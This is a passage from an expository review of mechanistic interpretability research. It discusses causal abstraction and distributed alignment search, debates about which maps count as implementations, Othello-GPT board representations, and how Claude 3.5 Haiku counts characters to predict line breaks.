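This could mean that the network uses some other algorithm, or that it spreads each variable over several neurons. They illustrate the second possibility with a network that computes "p and q". It has two hidden units, with activations 0.94p − 0.34q and 0.34p + 0.94q, and it answers "true" if their sum is above 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs.

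On the input p = 0, q = 1, we can try to change p to 1 by copying the first unit's activation from a run on p = 1, q = 1. That unit becomes 0.60 and the other stays at 0.94. Their sum of 1.54 is too low, so the network still outputs "false", although the algorithm's output would be "true". The replacement fails because each unit mixes p and q. But if we rotate the two activations by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly p and q. Replacing the first coordinate and rotating back gives the activations for p = 1, q = 1, and the network outputs "true".

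Distributed alignment search, the method they introduced, looks for such a rotation automatically. The researchers choose an algorithm, a layer, and the number of coordinates for each variable. The computer then runs the network on a base input and a source input, rotates both sets of activations, copies the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. If the output differs from the algorithm's prediction, the computer adjusts the rotation slightly. The network's weights never change. The final score, interchange-intervention accuracy, is the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

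The table shows the best scores for the three algorithms.

| What the algorithm records | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 67% | 53% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 99% | 65% | 50% |
| Which object comes first | 52% | 55% | 52% |

So the first layer matches the circuit perfectly once it is rotated. The 99% score for the algorithm with one relation is consistent with this, because a network that computes both relations also computes the first. When the researchers moved the directions they had found to the nearest individual neurons, the score for the algorithm with both relations fell to 73%.

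They also looked for the first object's identity within the part of the space that played the role of B1. A further rotation meant to pick out that identity scored about 50%, which suggests that this part of the space carries the relation between the objects but not their identities.

The same check gave a different result for a language model. Geiger, Wu and colleagues used a version of BERT trained to say whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "a man is talking to someone in a car" follows from "a man is talking to someone in a taxi". One candidate algorithm has a variable for whether the word in the first sentence ("taxi") implies the word in the second ("car"). At the model's ninth layer, this variable scored 100%. But further rotations within the variable's part of the space could separate out the identities of the two words with 97 to 98% accuracy. The model was storing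 both words there, and copying them from a source input let later layers work out the relation between them. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a network has already computed the variable at the place where the intervention works.

### What the inputs and outputs stand for

In the equality network, the search gives good evidence that later layers use part of the first layer the way the circuit uses B1. Whether that part stands for sameness, and sameness of what, depends on how the researchers translate inputs and outputs. They fix this translation before the search starts, and search only for the variables in between.

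In the opening section, the last two inputs stood for the expressions on two faces. If they instead describe two lamps, with 1 for on and 0 for off, B2 stands for the lamps being both on or both off. All 256 interventions on the hand-built network give the same results either way. They also give the same results if 1 means off, because reversing the code doesn't change whether two inputs match. The bit-comparison task in the previous section had the same symmetry.

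Geiger, Harding and Icard set aside the "thorny and important questions" of how inputs and outputs acquire their content. Causal abstraction only extends that content to the middle of the network. This limit matters little when researchers generate the inputs and know what each one is. In a language model, the inputs are text, so a variable in the middle can inherit content about the world only if the words already have such content for the model.

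### Any algorithm in any network

A more serious objection concerns use itself. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, then a network that meets five conditions implements every algorithm that solves its task:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
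- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron and leave at least one spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are easy to accept. Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly meet the second condition before training, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, but this seems rare in practice.

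Roughly, the proof works because a layer that has lost no information about the input determines every value that any algorithm could compute from that input. The function φ can therefore compute the value of B1, for example, and put it in a coordinate of its own. After an intervention, the inverse of φ can map the altered list to activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires, and the third condition guarantees that such activations exist. The map then performs computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

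Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small example of how this can happen. A circuit computes two values from its four inputs. D1 is 1 if the first pair matches, and D2 is the complete answer, computed in one step. The output copies D2, and nothing uses D1. This circuit doesn't seem to compare two relations. But we can define B1 as D1, and B2 as 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 otherwise. B2 then correctly records whether the second pair matches, and the translation is invertible.

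On the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so B1 is 1 and B2 is 0. If we set B1 to 0, leave B2 alone and translate back, D1 becomes 0 and D2 must become 1, because B2 = 0 means that D1 and D2 differ. The output changes to "same", as the algorithm predicts, but only because the translation also overwrote D2, which holds the answer. Changing D1 alone would have had no effect.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, had already raised this problem. They argued that simple theories of computation are trivial, because a loose enough mapping lets a physical system count as running almost any program. David Chalmers and others replied that the system's parts must also have the same causal relations as the parts of the program. The new theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if people can divide the system into parts however they like.

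### Perfect scores on untrained models

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues searched for some. For φ, they tried leaving the activations unchanged, rotating them, and passing them through a reversible neural network, which can learn complicated functions. On the equality task, rotations again scored much worse at the third layer than at the first. The reversible networks had nearly perfect scores at all three layers, so the finding that the relations are in the first layer depends on the choice of map. On an equality network with random weights, the most complex map scored more than 80%.

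They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, and it outputs the name that appears only once. Only the two larger of the four model sizes tested learn to do this. With a reversible network as φ, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly. The two smallest models had lower scores after training than before.

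An untrained model doesn't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover these cases. The map must have supplied the ability to solve it. The result is hard to accept as a discovery about the model, which had random weights and no algorithm for finding the right name.

Geiger, Harding and Icard read the experiments differently. They write that Sutter and colleagues found the required interventions strikingly difficult to identify, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. This fits the results for the algorithm that stores the first object, but not those for names or for the two relations. For that algorithm, the score stayed at around 50% with every type of map, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the reversible network having too little capacity, because further tests suggested that the information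 was present in the activations. The variable may also be harder to handle, since each object in the equality task consists of four real numbers, while the order of the names is a single bit.

The maps for names also had a weakness: they scored low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. The reversible networks could thus learn maps that worked for new sentences with familiar names, but not for sentences with unfamiliar ones.

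### Which maps should count?

One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The next layer of a network begins by multiplying activations by weights and adding the results, so it can easily read a value that is stored linearly. If finding the value requires a more complicated map, the network may not be able to find it either.

This restriction excludes the circuit with D1 and D2. Suppose a source differs from the base only in having D1 = 0 instead of 1. With a rotation, copying B1 from the source would move D2 by the same amount whether D2 started at 0 or at 1. But the algorithm requires D2 to rise if it started at 0 and fall if it started at 1.

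In the largest Pythia model tested, the score for linear maps rose during training roughly as the model got better at the task, while an eight-layer reversible network scored nearly 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear view, but they can't justify that formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may supply some of the answer. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had seen a similar effect in equality networks with random weights, where rotations scored above chance once the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

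A bigger problem is that some networks store information in other ways. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's order of magnitude, and no linear map can separate the two. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model, but a researcher who uses only linear maps would miss one if it existed.

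Another reply is to require that a vehicle have its content independently of its role in the algorithm. In the circuit with two values, we would then count a state as B2 only if we had a separate reason to think it stands for the second pair matching. This would rule out many contrived maps, but researchers would have to answer the question of grounding before the question of use, without help from causal abstraction. The opening section described the opposite dependence, in which the algorithm helps to identify the vehicles.

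Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer the permissive definition. Even a contrived map gives complete control over the network, at least in principle, so they count it as an implementation. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation, because a good explanation should also help predict what the system will do in new situations. If a child can compare shapes and faces, we might suppose that the child has learned the general algorithm and expect the child to compare arrows pointing up or down correctly too. If the child fails, we should conclude that the state we called B2 stands at best for sameness within a limited domain.

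The hand-built network also has a limited domain. On the inputs 0, 1, 0, 200, neither pair matches, so it should answer "same". The first layer handles both pairs correctly, but the output is 199 − 0.99 − 198 = 0.01, which means "different". The circuit describes this network perfectly for inputs of 0 and 1, but that doesn't show how the network will handle an input of 200.

### Predicting when a model will be right

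Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing the algorithm a model uses helps predict its answers. They used linear maps to find the variables of several algorithms in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, then changed the questions in ways that shouldn't matter and tried to predict which answers would be wrong.

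In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. The task comes from *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), which extended distributed alignment search to a larger language model. To judge the model's answer to a new question, Huang and colleagues copied the variable's value from that question into runs on questions the model had answered correctly. They then counted how often the outputs matched the algorithm's predictions. If the model is handling the new question in the usual way, most of the outputs should match.

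They compared this with two methods that don't require knowing the algorithm. One uses the model's confidence in its answer, and the other trains a probe on the activations at the end of the question to recognise correct answers. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Confidence | Probe | Copying the variable |
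|---|---|---|---|
| Price, usual format | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Price, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Who receives the object, usual names | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Who receives the object, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |

On prices in the usual format, the probe was the best of the three, but its score dropped to 0.627 when the currency changed. The score of the method based on the algorithm dropped much less. This method did best in eight of the ten tests with changed questions, and its average score was 13.84% higher than earlier methods'. On ordinary questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it did no better than confidence, probably because the known algorithm is very incomplete and the questions share little except their format.

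Predicting correctness can also help researchers choose between maps that score equally well on interventions. Huang and colleagues found that maps with higher interchange-intervention accuracy generally predicted correctness better, except when that accuracy was close to 100%. Some vehicles in early layers strongly affected the output but poorly predicted whether the answer would be right. The model probably computes these values easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

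This is good evidence that knowing how a model uses a variable can be useful in practice. It is weaker evidence for preferring linear maps, because Huang and colleagues didn't try non-linear ones. Sutter and colleagues' maps failed on unfamiliar names, which suggests that the prediction test would catch some of the contrived cases. The test is also relevant to input grounding, because if a method still works with a new currency, that shows the new format can set the variable in the usual way. The test doesn't show whether the variable stands for prices or for numbers in a text.

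### Two inputs that are always equal

Jørgensen's *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a problem that arises even without complicated maps. In its example, a model has two inputs that are always equal, and only the first affects the output. A simpler model in which the second input causes the output gets every output right, and it is a valid abstraction by Jørgensen's formal definition. The definition requires only that every intervention on the simpler model have some counterpart in the original with matching results, and that counterpart may change the first input as well as the second. Jørgensen believes that similar definitions have the same problem, including one in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

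The mistake shows up when the inputs differ, because the simpler model then follows the wrong one. One commenter suggested adding to the explanation the condition that the inputs are equal, arguing that explanations that hold only for typical inputs can still be useful as long as that limit is stated. Jørgensen agreed that the condition would make the predictions correct, but not that it would make the explanation a good one, because the second input has no effect even when the inputs are equal.

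Jørgensen seems right about this. An experimenter who can change one variable at a time doesn't have to accept the simpler model, because changing the second variable alone would leave the output unchanged. The puzzle is therefore mainly a reason to be strict about which interventions an explanation must account for.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe such problems in terms of identifiability. Hypotheses that a researcher can't tell apart with the available observations and interventions form an equivalence class, and the evidence can support the class but not any one member over the others. If a text's sentiment and topic always change together, for example, no amount of such data will show which of them a direction in the activations follows. They compare this to having two iron filings that look and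 weigh the same, only one of which is magnetised, and needing a magnet to tell them apart.

On this view, a claim about a mechanism should list the interventions behind it and the alternatives they leave open, which may be numerous. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) examined the strategy of first proposing an algorithm and then searching for it in a network. They showed that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match several parts of a network.

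Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an intervention may show that a component matters without showing what it does. When researchers switch off some of a language model's attention heads, which move information between words, later components can partly make up for the loss. The change in the output then reflects both the missing heads and this compensation. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance which operation a component performs, which later quantities should change after an intervention, and which should stay the same. They similarly caution that a mechanism inside a model trained on scientific data can suggest hypotheses about the world, but testing them takes evidence from outside the model.

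## The Othello board: how the choice of label changed the finding

The networks in the equality task received the objects they had to compare, but Othello-GPT, one of the most studied small models in interpretability, receives only a list of moves. Its input never includes the state of the board, which is the concept that interests researchers.

Othello is a game for two players on a board of 64 squares. It begins with four discs in the centre, and black and white then take turns to add one. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The player turns over the trapped discs, which changes their colour, and this can happen to the same disc several times in a game.

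*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received each move as one of 60 arbitrary numbers, one for each square except the four in the centre. It was not given the rules, a board, or a list of which squares are neighbours. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this, because a model trained without any game that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

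### Black and white, mine and theirs

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which were small two-layer networks, got as few as 1.7% wrong. The researchers concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a linear form.

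A non-linear probe might be working out the board itself, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns. Two results count against this. The same kind of probe got at least 25% of squares wrong on an untrained network, so it couldn't work out the board alone. Li and colleagues also adjusted the model's activations in small steps until the probe's output changed for one chosen square, then let the model finish its computation. If the board with that change had eight legal moves, they took the model's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On boards that no legal game could produce, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

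A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studied the same model with different labels. It labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Labels | Probe | Squares read correctly, best layer | Errors after flipping a disc |
|---|---|---|---|
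| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% | not reported |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 98.7% | 0.12 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | 99.6% | 0.10 |

A little algebra explains the difference. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs. Let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. Suppose the activations store m and t linearly. A linear probe can then only compute a score of the form am + bt + c. To tell black from white, the score must be positive for a black disc on both black's turn (m = 1, t = 1) and white's turn (m = −1, t = −1). Those two scores add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The score must also be negative for a white disc on either turn. Those two scores also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No linear probe can meet both conditions, but a linear probe can report m by setting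 a to 1 and b and c to 0.

Editing became simpler for the same reason. To turn a disc black, an experimenter has to raise m on black's turn and lower it on white's, so no single direction works. To make a disc "mine", the experimenter always raises m. Nanda and colleagues did this by adding one vector to the activations at each layer.

Li and colleagues were right that the model tracks the board, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other. But they wrongly assumed that the network's variable stood for a disc's colour. They therefore needed a complicated function to read a simple vehicle, and they attributed the complication to the network. This mistake wasn't apparent from the non-linear probe's high score, but the linear probe's failure was a clue to it, which is a practical reason to start with the linear maps discussed in the previous section.

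Even so, a network may not have one true set of labels, and the best label for a value depends partly on how the network uses it. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The second seems more natural if the network is computing gravity, which depends on the squared distance.

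Even the labels "mine" and "theirs" may leave some structure out. The linear probes use 192 directions, three for each square. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe that learns one vector r for each square, one vector f for each of the three labels, and a function that turns the activations into a matrix B. It scores each pair of square and label as rᵀBf. This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 adjustable numbers, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes, and edits based on it left almost no errors. The 192 directions therefore seem to be combinations of two smaller sets of vectors, one for squares and one for labels.

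### Counting mistakes

The rules and the list of moves determine the board. Researchers can therefore compute the correct value of every square and count how often a probe's reading differs from it. At 99.6% accuracy, a probe misreads about one square in every four boards on average.

High accuracy would mean less if simpler information gave nearly the same result. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, uses "floor" for the score that the simpler information allows. A probe score at or below the floor doesn't show that the network has worked out anything more. Nanda and colleagues give one floor for Othello, where always guessing the most common colour for each square at that point in the game gets 61.8% of squares right. Someone who knew the moves but ignored captures, assuming every disc keeps its first colour, would probably do better.

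However, the activations also carry information about captures. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score of 97.1. When they subtracted the probe's direction for one flipped disc, the model's predictions mostly changed to match a board without that flip, with 0.486 errors instead of 1.686.

A wrong reading could still come from an error in the probe. By Harding's criterion, a state misrepresents a square if it causes later layers to process the square as something it isn't. The editing experiments produce such errors deliberately, since the model then predicts moves that are legal only on the edited board. Errors that arise without editing are harder to classify. The probes become less accurate late in the game, and *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the model gives to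 illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58. To show that the board representation causes these errors, someone would have to check whether the illegal moves are legal on the board the probe decodes.

### Many local rules

The model can't work out the board by replaying the game one move at a time, as a person would, because a game can need 60 updates in sequence and the model has only eight layers. A layer processing move 30 can use what earlier layers computed for move 29, but not the finished board after move 29, which becomes available only at a later layer.

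A square is empty if nobody has played there, so finding the empty squares doesn't require replaying the game. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer pass on information about which moves have been played. A linear probe separates empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before those heads act and 98.9% immediately afterwards.

Working out who owns each disc is harder. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) traced one rule in the first two layers. If the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the rule shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is right when the move captured the discs in between. But the rule doesn't depend on who owned them, so it also fires when B4 or C4 still belongs to the player about to move. Later layers usually correct the error.

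Other neurons detect arrangements of discs that make a move legal. There are 1,036 such patterns, between 15 and 18 for each square. Lin and colleagues found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that identified about three quarters of them almost perfectly. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated the search. Short decision trees, which apply up to four yes-or-no tests to the board, described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well.

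To test whether the model uses these neurons, Singh and colleagues switched off the ones that matched one pattern. On squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made it legal. The effect is specific to the pattern, but the probability usually stayed above that threshold, so the model must have other ways of identifying the move.

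The model may not always use the full board to find legal moves. From about move 30, it sometimes has all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the layer where the probes first read the whole board correctly, and this becomes more common towards the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues may be enough once few squares are empty and most of them are legal. But edits to the model's representation of the board worked late in the game too, leaving 0.112 errors on average instead of 1.988.

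Lin and colleagues couldn't rule out that the model follows a single procedure, but their best guess is that it has only many independent rules of thumb. A commenter objected that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also carries out a long series of local checks, which would look just as unrelated if a processor ran them all at once. If a short description such as "check this pattern at every square" generates all the rules, together they could be an algorithm running in parallel. This objection seems fair for the pattern neurons, which check what the rules of Othello require, but it applies less well to the rule for A4, which is sometimes wrong.

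### What the model carries over to new tasks

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) raised a more serious challenge in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They asked whether a model trained on Othello relies on the board when it learns something new. They randomly assigned a 0 or a 1 to each board, then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 100 lists of moves, where each list had the label of the board it led to. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and compared the resulting models' answers on other lists. All the lists came from different orderings of the same ten moves, so a model couldn't do well only by noting which squares were occupied.

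If a model generalises from the board, it should give the same answer to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and its answers to different boards should be unrelated. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 on the first test and 0.624 on the second. A transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.708 and 0.843. Yet the trained model's top prediction in ordinary play was legal 99.9% of the time.

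Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models group boards by their legal next moves. When two different boards had the same legal moves, the transformer's score for telling them apart was 0.458, compared with 0.625 when the legal moves differed. Four other types of network showed the same tendency. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned models to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the true board.

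This suggests that the content is coarser than "board state", but it explains little of the low score. The score for all pairs of different boards, 0.624, is almost the same as the score for pairs with different legal moves. Pairs with the same legal moves can therefore make up only about 1% of the total. The model also did poorly on the other 99%.

Part of the reason may be that random labels don't depend on how similar two boards are. Two boards that differ in one disc have 63 squares in common, so a network that learns from individual squares will tend to give them the same answer, even though their random labels are unrelated. This can't explain the score of 0.703, though. The fine-tuned models often gave different answers to two lists of moves that lead to the same board, so they must have relied on something besides the board, perhaps the order of the moves.

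The same paper found that training on Othello helped with less arbitrary tasks. When fine-tuned to predict which colour had more discs, the transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% without the earlier training. The earlier training also raised its accuracy at predicting which half of the board held more black discs, from 85.5% to 96.5%. The board information is therefore available for new tasks, even if fine-tuning doesn't make the model depend on it alone.

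No later study seems to have repeated the random-label test on Othello. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) follows up a different part of the paper, on a model that predicts planets' orbits. The choice of training games also matters. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Vafa and others, which found that a model trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. A model trained on random games did not do this.

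### A game, a board or a list of moves

Anything the model computes is a function of the list of moves, so no experiment can rule out that the model represents just some regularity in those lists. Researchers can only ask whether a description in terms of a board is simpler and predicts more. The edits to boards that no legal game can reach suggest that it does, because no list in training could have shown the model which moves are legal on those boards.

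Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, separated the list of moves from the board more directly. They trained one model on both ordinary Othello and a variant in which a capture flips only the two outermost trapped discs, so the same list can lead to two different boards. The model used nearly the same directions for both games, and the differences were largest on the squares where the two boards most often differ. They also found a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers that tracks which game is in progress. Steering this circuit changed which rules the model applied to the same list. They tested this on lists that were legal in both games, counting only the next moves that one game allowed and the other didn't. Steering one way raised the share of probability on ordinary Othello's moves from 0.48 to 0.68, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.01.

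In another experiment, a model was trained on both ordinary Othello and a copy with scrambled names for the squares. The directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. After a rotation to align them, the average similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated in the same way. The model had learned the same structure under both sets of names.

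This is good evidence for a board-like structure, but it also means that the structure doesn't depend on which name goes with which square. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the link between each move and a particular square as a convention that people supply. Someone who lost the key to the 60 numbers could work out which squares are neighbours, but not which corner is A1, because rotating the board 180 degrees leaves the starting position and the rules unchanged. The structure narrows down the labels without settling all of them, as in Wentworth's diagram of the wet pavement.

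Structure also doesn't show that the squares belong to a board game. A panel of 64 lamps, each off, red or green, could follow the same rules and produce the same lists. One could instead use the source of the training data to decide what the model's states stand for. The random games came from a program, so the states of the model trained on them would stand for entries in that program's record of the board, while those of the championship model would stand for positions in games that people played. Every probe and edit described here is compatible with both the structural account and the source-based one, so choosing between them requires a theory of reference as well as experiments on the network.

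## Counting characters before a line break: both questions answered

Emails, court rulings and program code often have a maximum line width. To predict where the lines end, a language model has to compare the space left on a line with the length of the next word. A person can see at a glance whether the word fits, but a model receives text as a list of numbers, one for each token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark), and the numbers don't show how long the tokens are. As with the Othello board, the input determines the space left on the line but doesn't include it explicitly.

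Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, solves this problem. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put in new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, always between words. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

The main example has a limit of 50 characters per line. The current line ends with the word "called" at character 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With the space before it, "aluminum" needs nine characters, but only eight are left, so the model should start a new line. If the next word were "tin", it would fit, because it needs only four characters including the space.

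### From tokens to a running count

The model's vector for each token contains information about the token's length. Attention heads then combine the lengths of the tokens on the line, but no single head adds them all up.

In the archival version of the study, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) describe one head in the first layer that attends to the last line break for about the first four tokens of a line. There, it pushes the count towards 5 to 20 characters, because three tokens usually have about 15. Further along the line, it attends to the four to eight most recent tokens. Its default estimate is then 40 characters, or about eight tokens of five characters each, which it lowers if those tokens are short and raises if they are long. Other heads do the same at different distances from the line break, and heads in the second layer refine the result.

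The five main heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect. Eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97, and a linear probe on all the activations at that point reaches 0.985. Another set of probes, one for each count from 1 to 150, has a typical error of five characters.

Counting tokens alone would probably give a larger error. Tokens average 4.5 characters. If their lengths have a standard deviation of 2.5, twenty tokens make about 90 characters, with a typical error of 2.5 × √20, or about 11. The model's error of five characters suggests that it takes individual token lengths into account, which fits the way the heads correct for short and long tokens.

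The vehicle for the count is a position along a curve, although the linear probe's success might suggest that the model stores the count along a single direction. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count, the 150 averages formed a twisting curve that looks like a helix in its three main dimensions. Six dimensions contain 95% of the variation between the averages.

The researchers had first noticed ten features, each active over a range of character counts, such as 35 to 55. Two or three neighbouring features are active at a time, and together the ten reproduce the curve closely. Someone who looked at only one of them could easily miss that it was part of a counter. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this local way of capturing a curve, where each feature covers one stretch, from a global way, where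 a small group of features spans the space containing the whole curve.

### Comparing the count with the line width

The activations at each line break contain a similar count for the line that has just ended. The researchers had not expected to find the line width only there. They trained their first probes before looking at any features, and those probes targeted a mixture of position and width. As with the colours in Othello, probing was not much help until the researchers had found the model's own variables.

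Some attention heads compare the current character count with the line width. A head scores a pair of tokens by transforming the activations of each and taking their dot product, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. If the model represented the count and the width as single numbers, the score would be proportional to their product, so a high score wouldn't mean that the line was nearly full. For example, 42 characters on a 50-character line would give a product of 2,100 with eight characters left, while 60 characters on a 100-character line would give 6,000 with 40 left.

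A curve solves this problem. In a simplified version, the counts lie on a circle, with count i at (cos iθ, sin iθ) and width k at (cos kθ, sin kθ). If the head rotates the count forward by d characters, the score is

cos((k − i − d)θ)

This is highest when exactly d characters are left, whatever the width. If d is 8 and θ is 2 degrees, the score is 1 at character 42 of 50 but still 0.91 at character 30. On a second circle with θ at 10 degrees, the two scores are 1 and −0.5, which are much easier to tell apart. The second circle repeats every 36 characters, though, so the head needs both circles. The extra dimensions of the model's curve similarly help separate character counts.

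Gurnee and colleagues report that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the directions for count and width have a similarity of at most about 0.25 before one of these heads transforms them. Afterwards the similarity is close to 1, and a count best matches a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. The rotation here is in the model's own weights, whereas in the equality task it came from the researchers' search.

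One head alone can't measure the remaining space. The first head examined gives similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters are left, but the combined outputs of several heads with different offsets can distinguish the two cases.

Near the end of the model, the space left on the line and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions. The model should break the line when the word is longer than the space. If the two lengths are plotted on perpendicular axes, a straight line separates these cases from the rest. On real text, a boundary of this kind distinguished places with and without a line break with a score of 0.91, where guessing would score 0.5. In the main example, an attribution graph (a diagram of how features influence one another) showed a feature for an approaching line end and a feature for the word "aluminum" jointly activating a third feature, which made a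 line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely.

### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that represent it from the activations in an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break, but hardly changed elsewhere.

They also replaced the count in the main example with other values. Let a be the activation vector, μ₄₂ the average vector for a count of 42, and μ_c the average for the new count c. The new activations are

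a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They did this at the last two tokens in three neighbouring layers, adjusting the count at the earlier token to match. A count of 30, for example, would leave 20 characters, plenty of room for "aluminum". Changing only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether the model broke the line. At a later stage, replacing the number of characters left also changed the prediction.

This is strong evidence that the model uses the count, because the curve that best represents the count also controls the line break. The intervention only adds and subtracts fixed averages, so the result is unlikely to depend on the kind of contrived map that fitted untrained models.

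### Miscounting after a pair of symbols

The researchers also found text that seems to make the model miscount. In a git diff, a listing of changes to program code, the symbols "@@" can mark the point from which a line's length should be counted. In such listings, some of the heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attend to "@@". When the researchers inserted "@@" into the main example without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it too, which disrupted the prediction of a line break.

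They then tried 180 pairs of characters. A line break had a probability of 0.79 in the original text, and it remained the top prediction with most pairs. A few pairs had a much larger effect, and most of these came from program code, such as "||", ">>" and "}}". Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

The model probably measures from the wrong starting point. It would then represent the length of the text after "@@" as the length of the whole line, and later layers would process that value as usual. By Harding's criterion, this is a misrepresentation, caused by an ordinary input rather than an edit to the activations.

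Another test supports this explanation. When the researchers asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter, inserting "@@" could change its answer. But if the text after "@@" was longer than the other line, the model still correctly chose the other line. The evidence is indirect because it consists of changes in attention and answers. A probe reading on the altered text would help show whether the error is in the current count or in the width of an earlier line.

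Two reasons support calling this an error rather than saying that the state stands for the number of characters since the last line break or code symbol. Different symbols disrupt the prediction to different degrees, so that description would need a long list of exceptions. Training also penalizes missed line breaks in ordinary prose, whatever symbols come before them.

### Why this case is easier than most

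The count is a property of the text, and a short program can compute it exactly. Researchers can therefore label any number of examples without making judgements, and they can add a character to a line and know the new correct value. They don't need a theory of how the model's states refer to things beyond its text. The only link they need is the fixed table that converts token numbers into characters.

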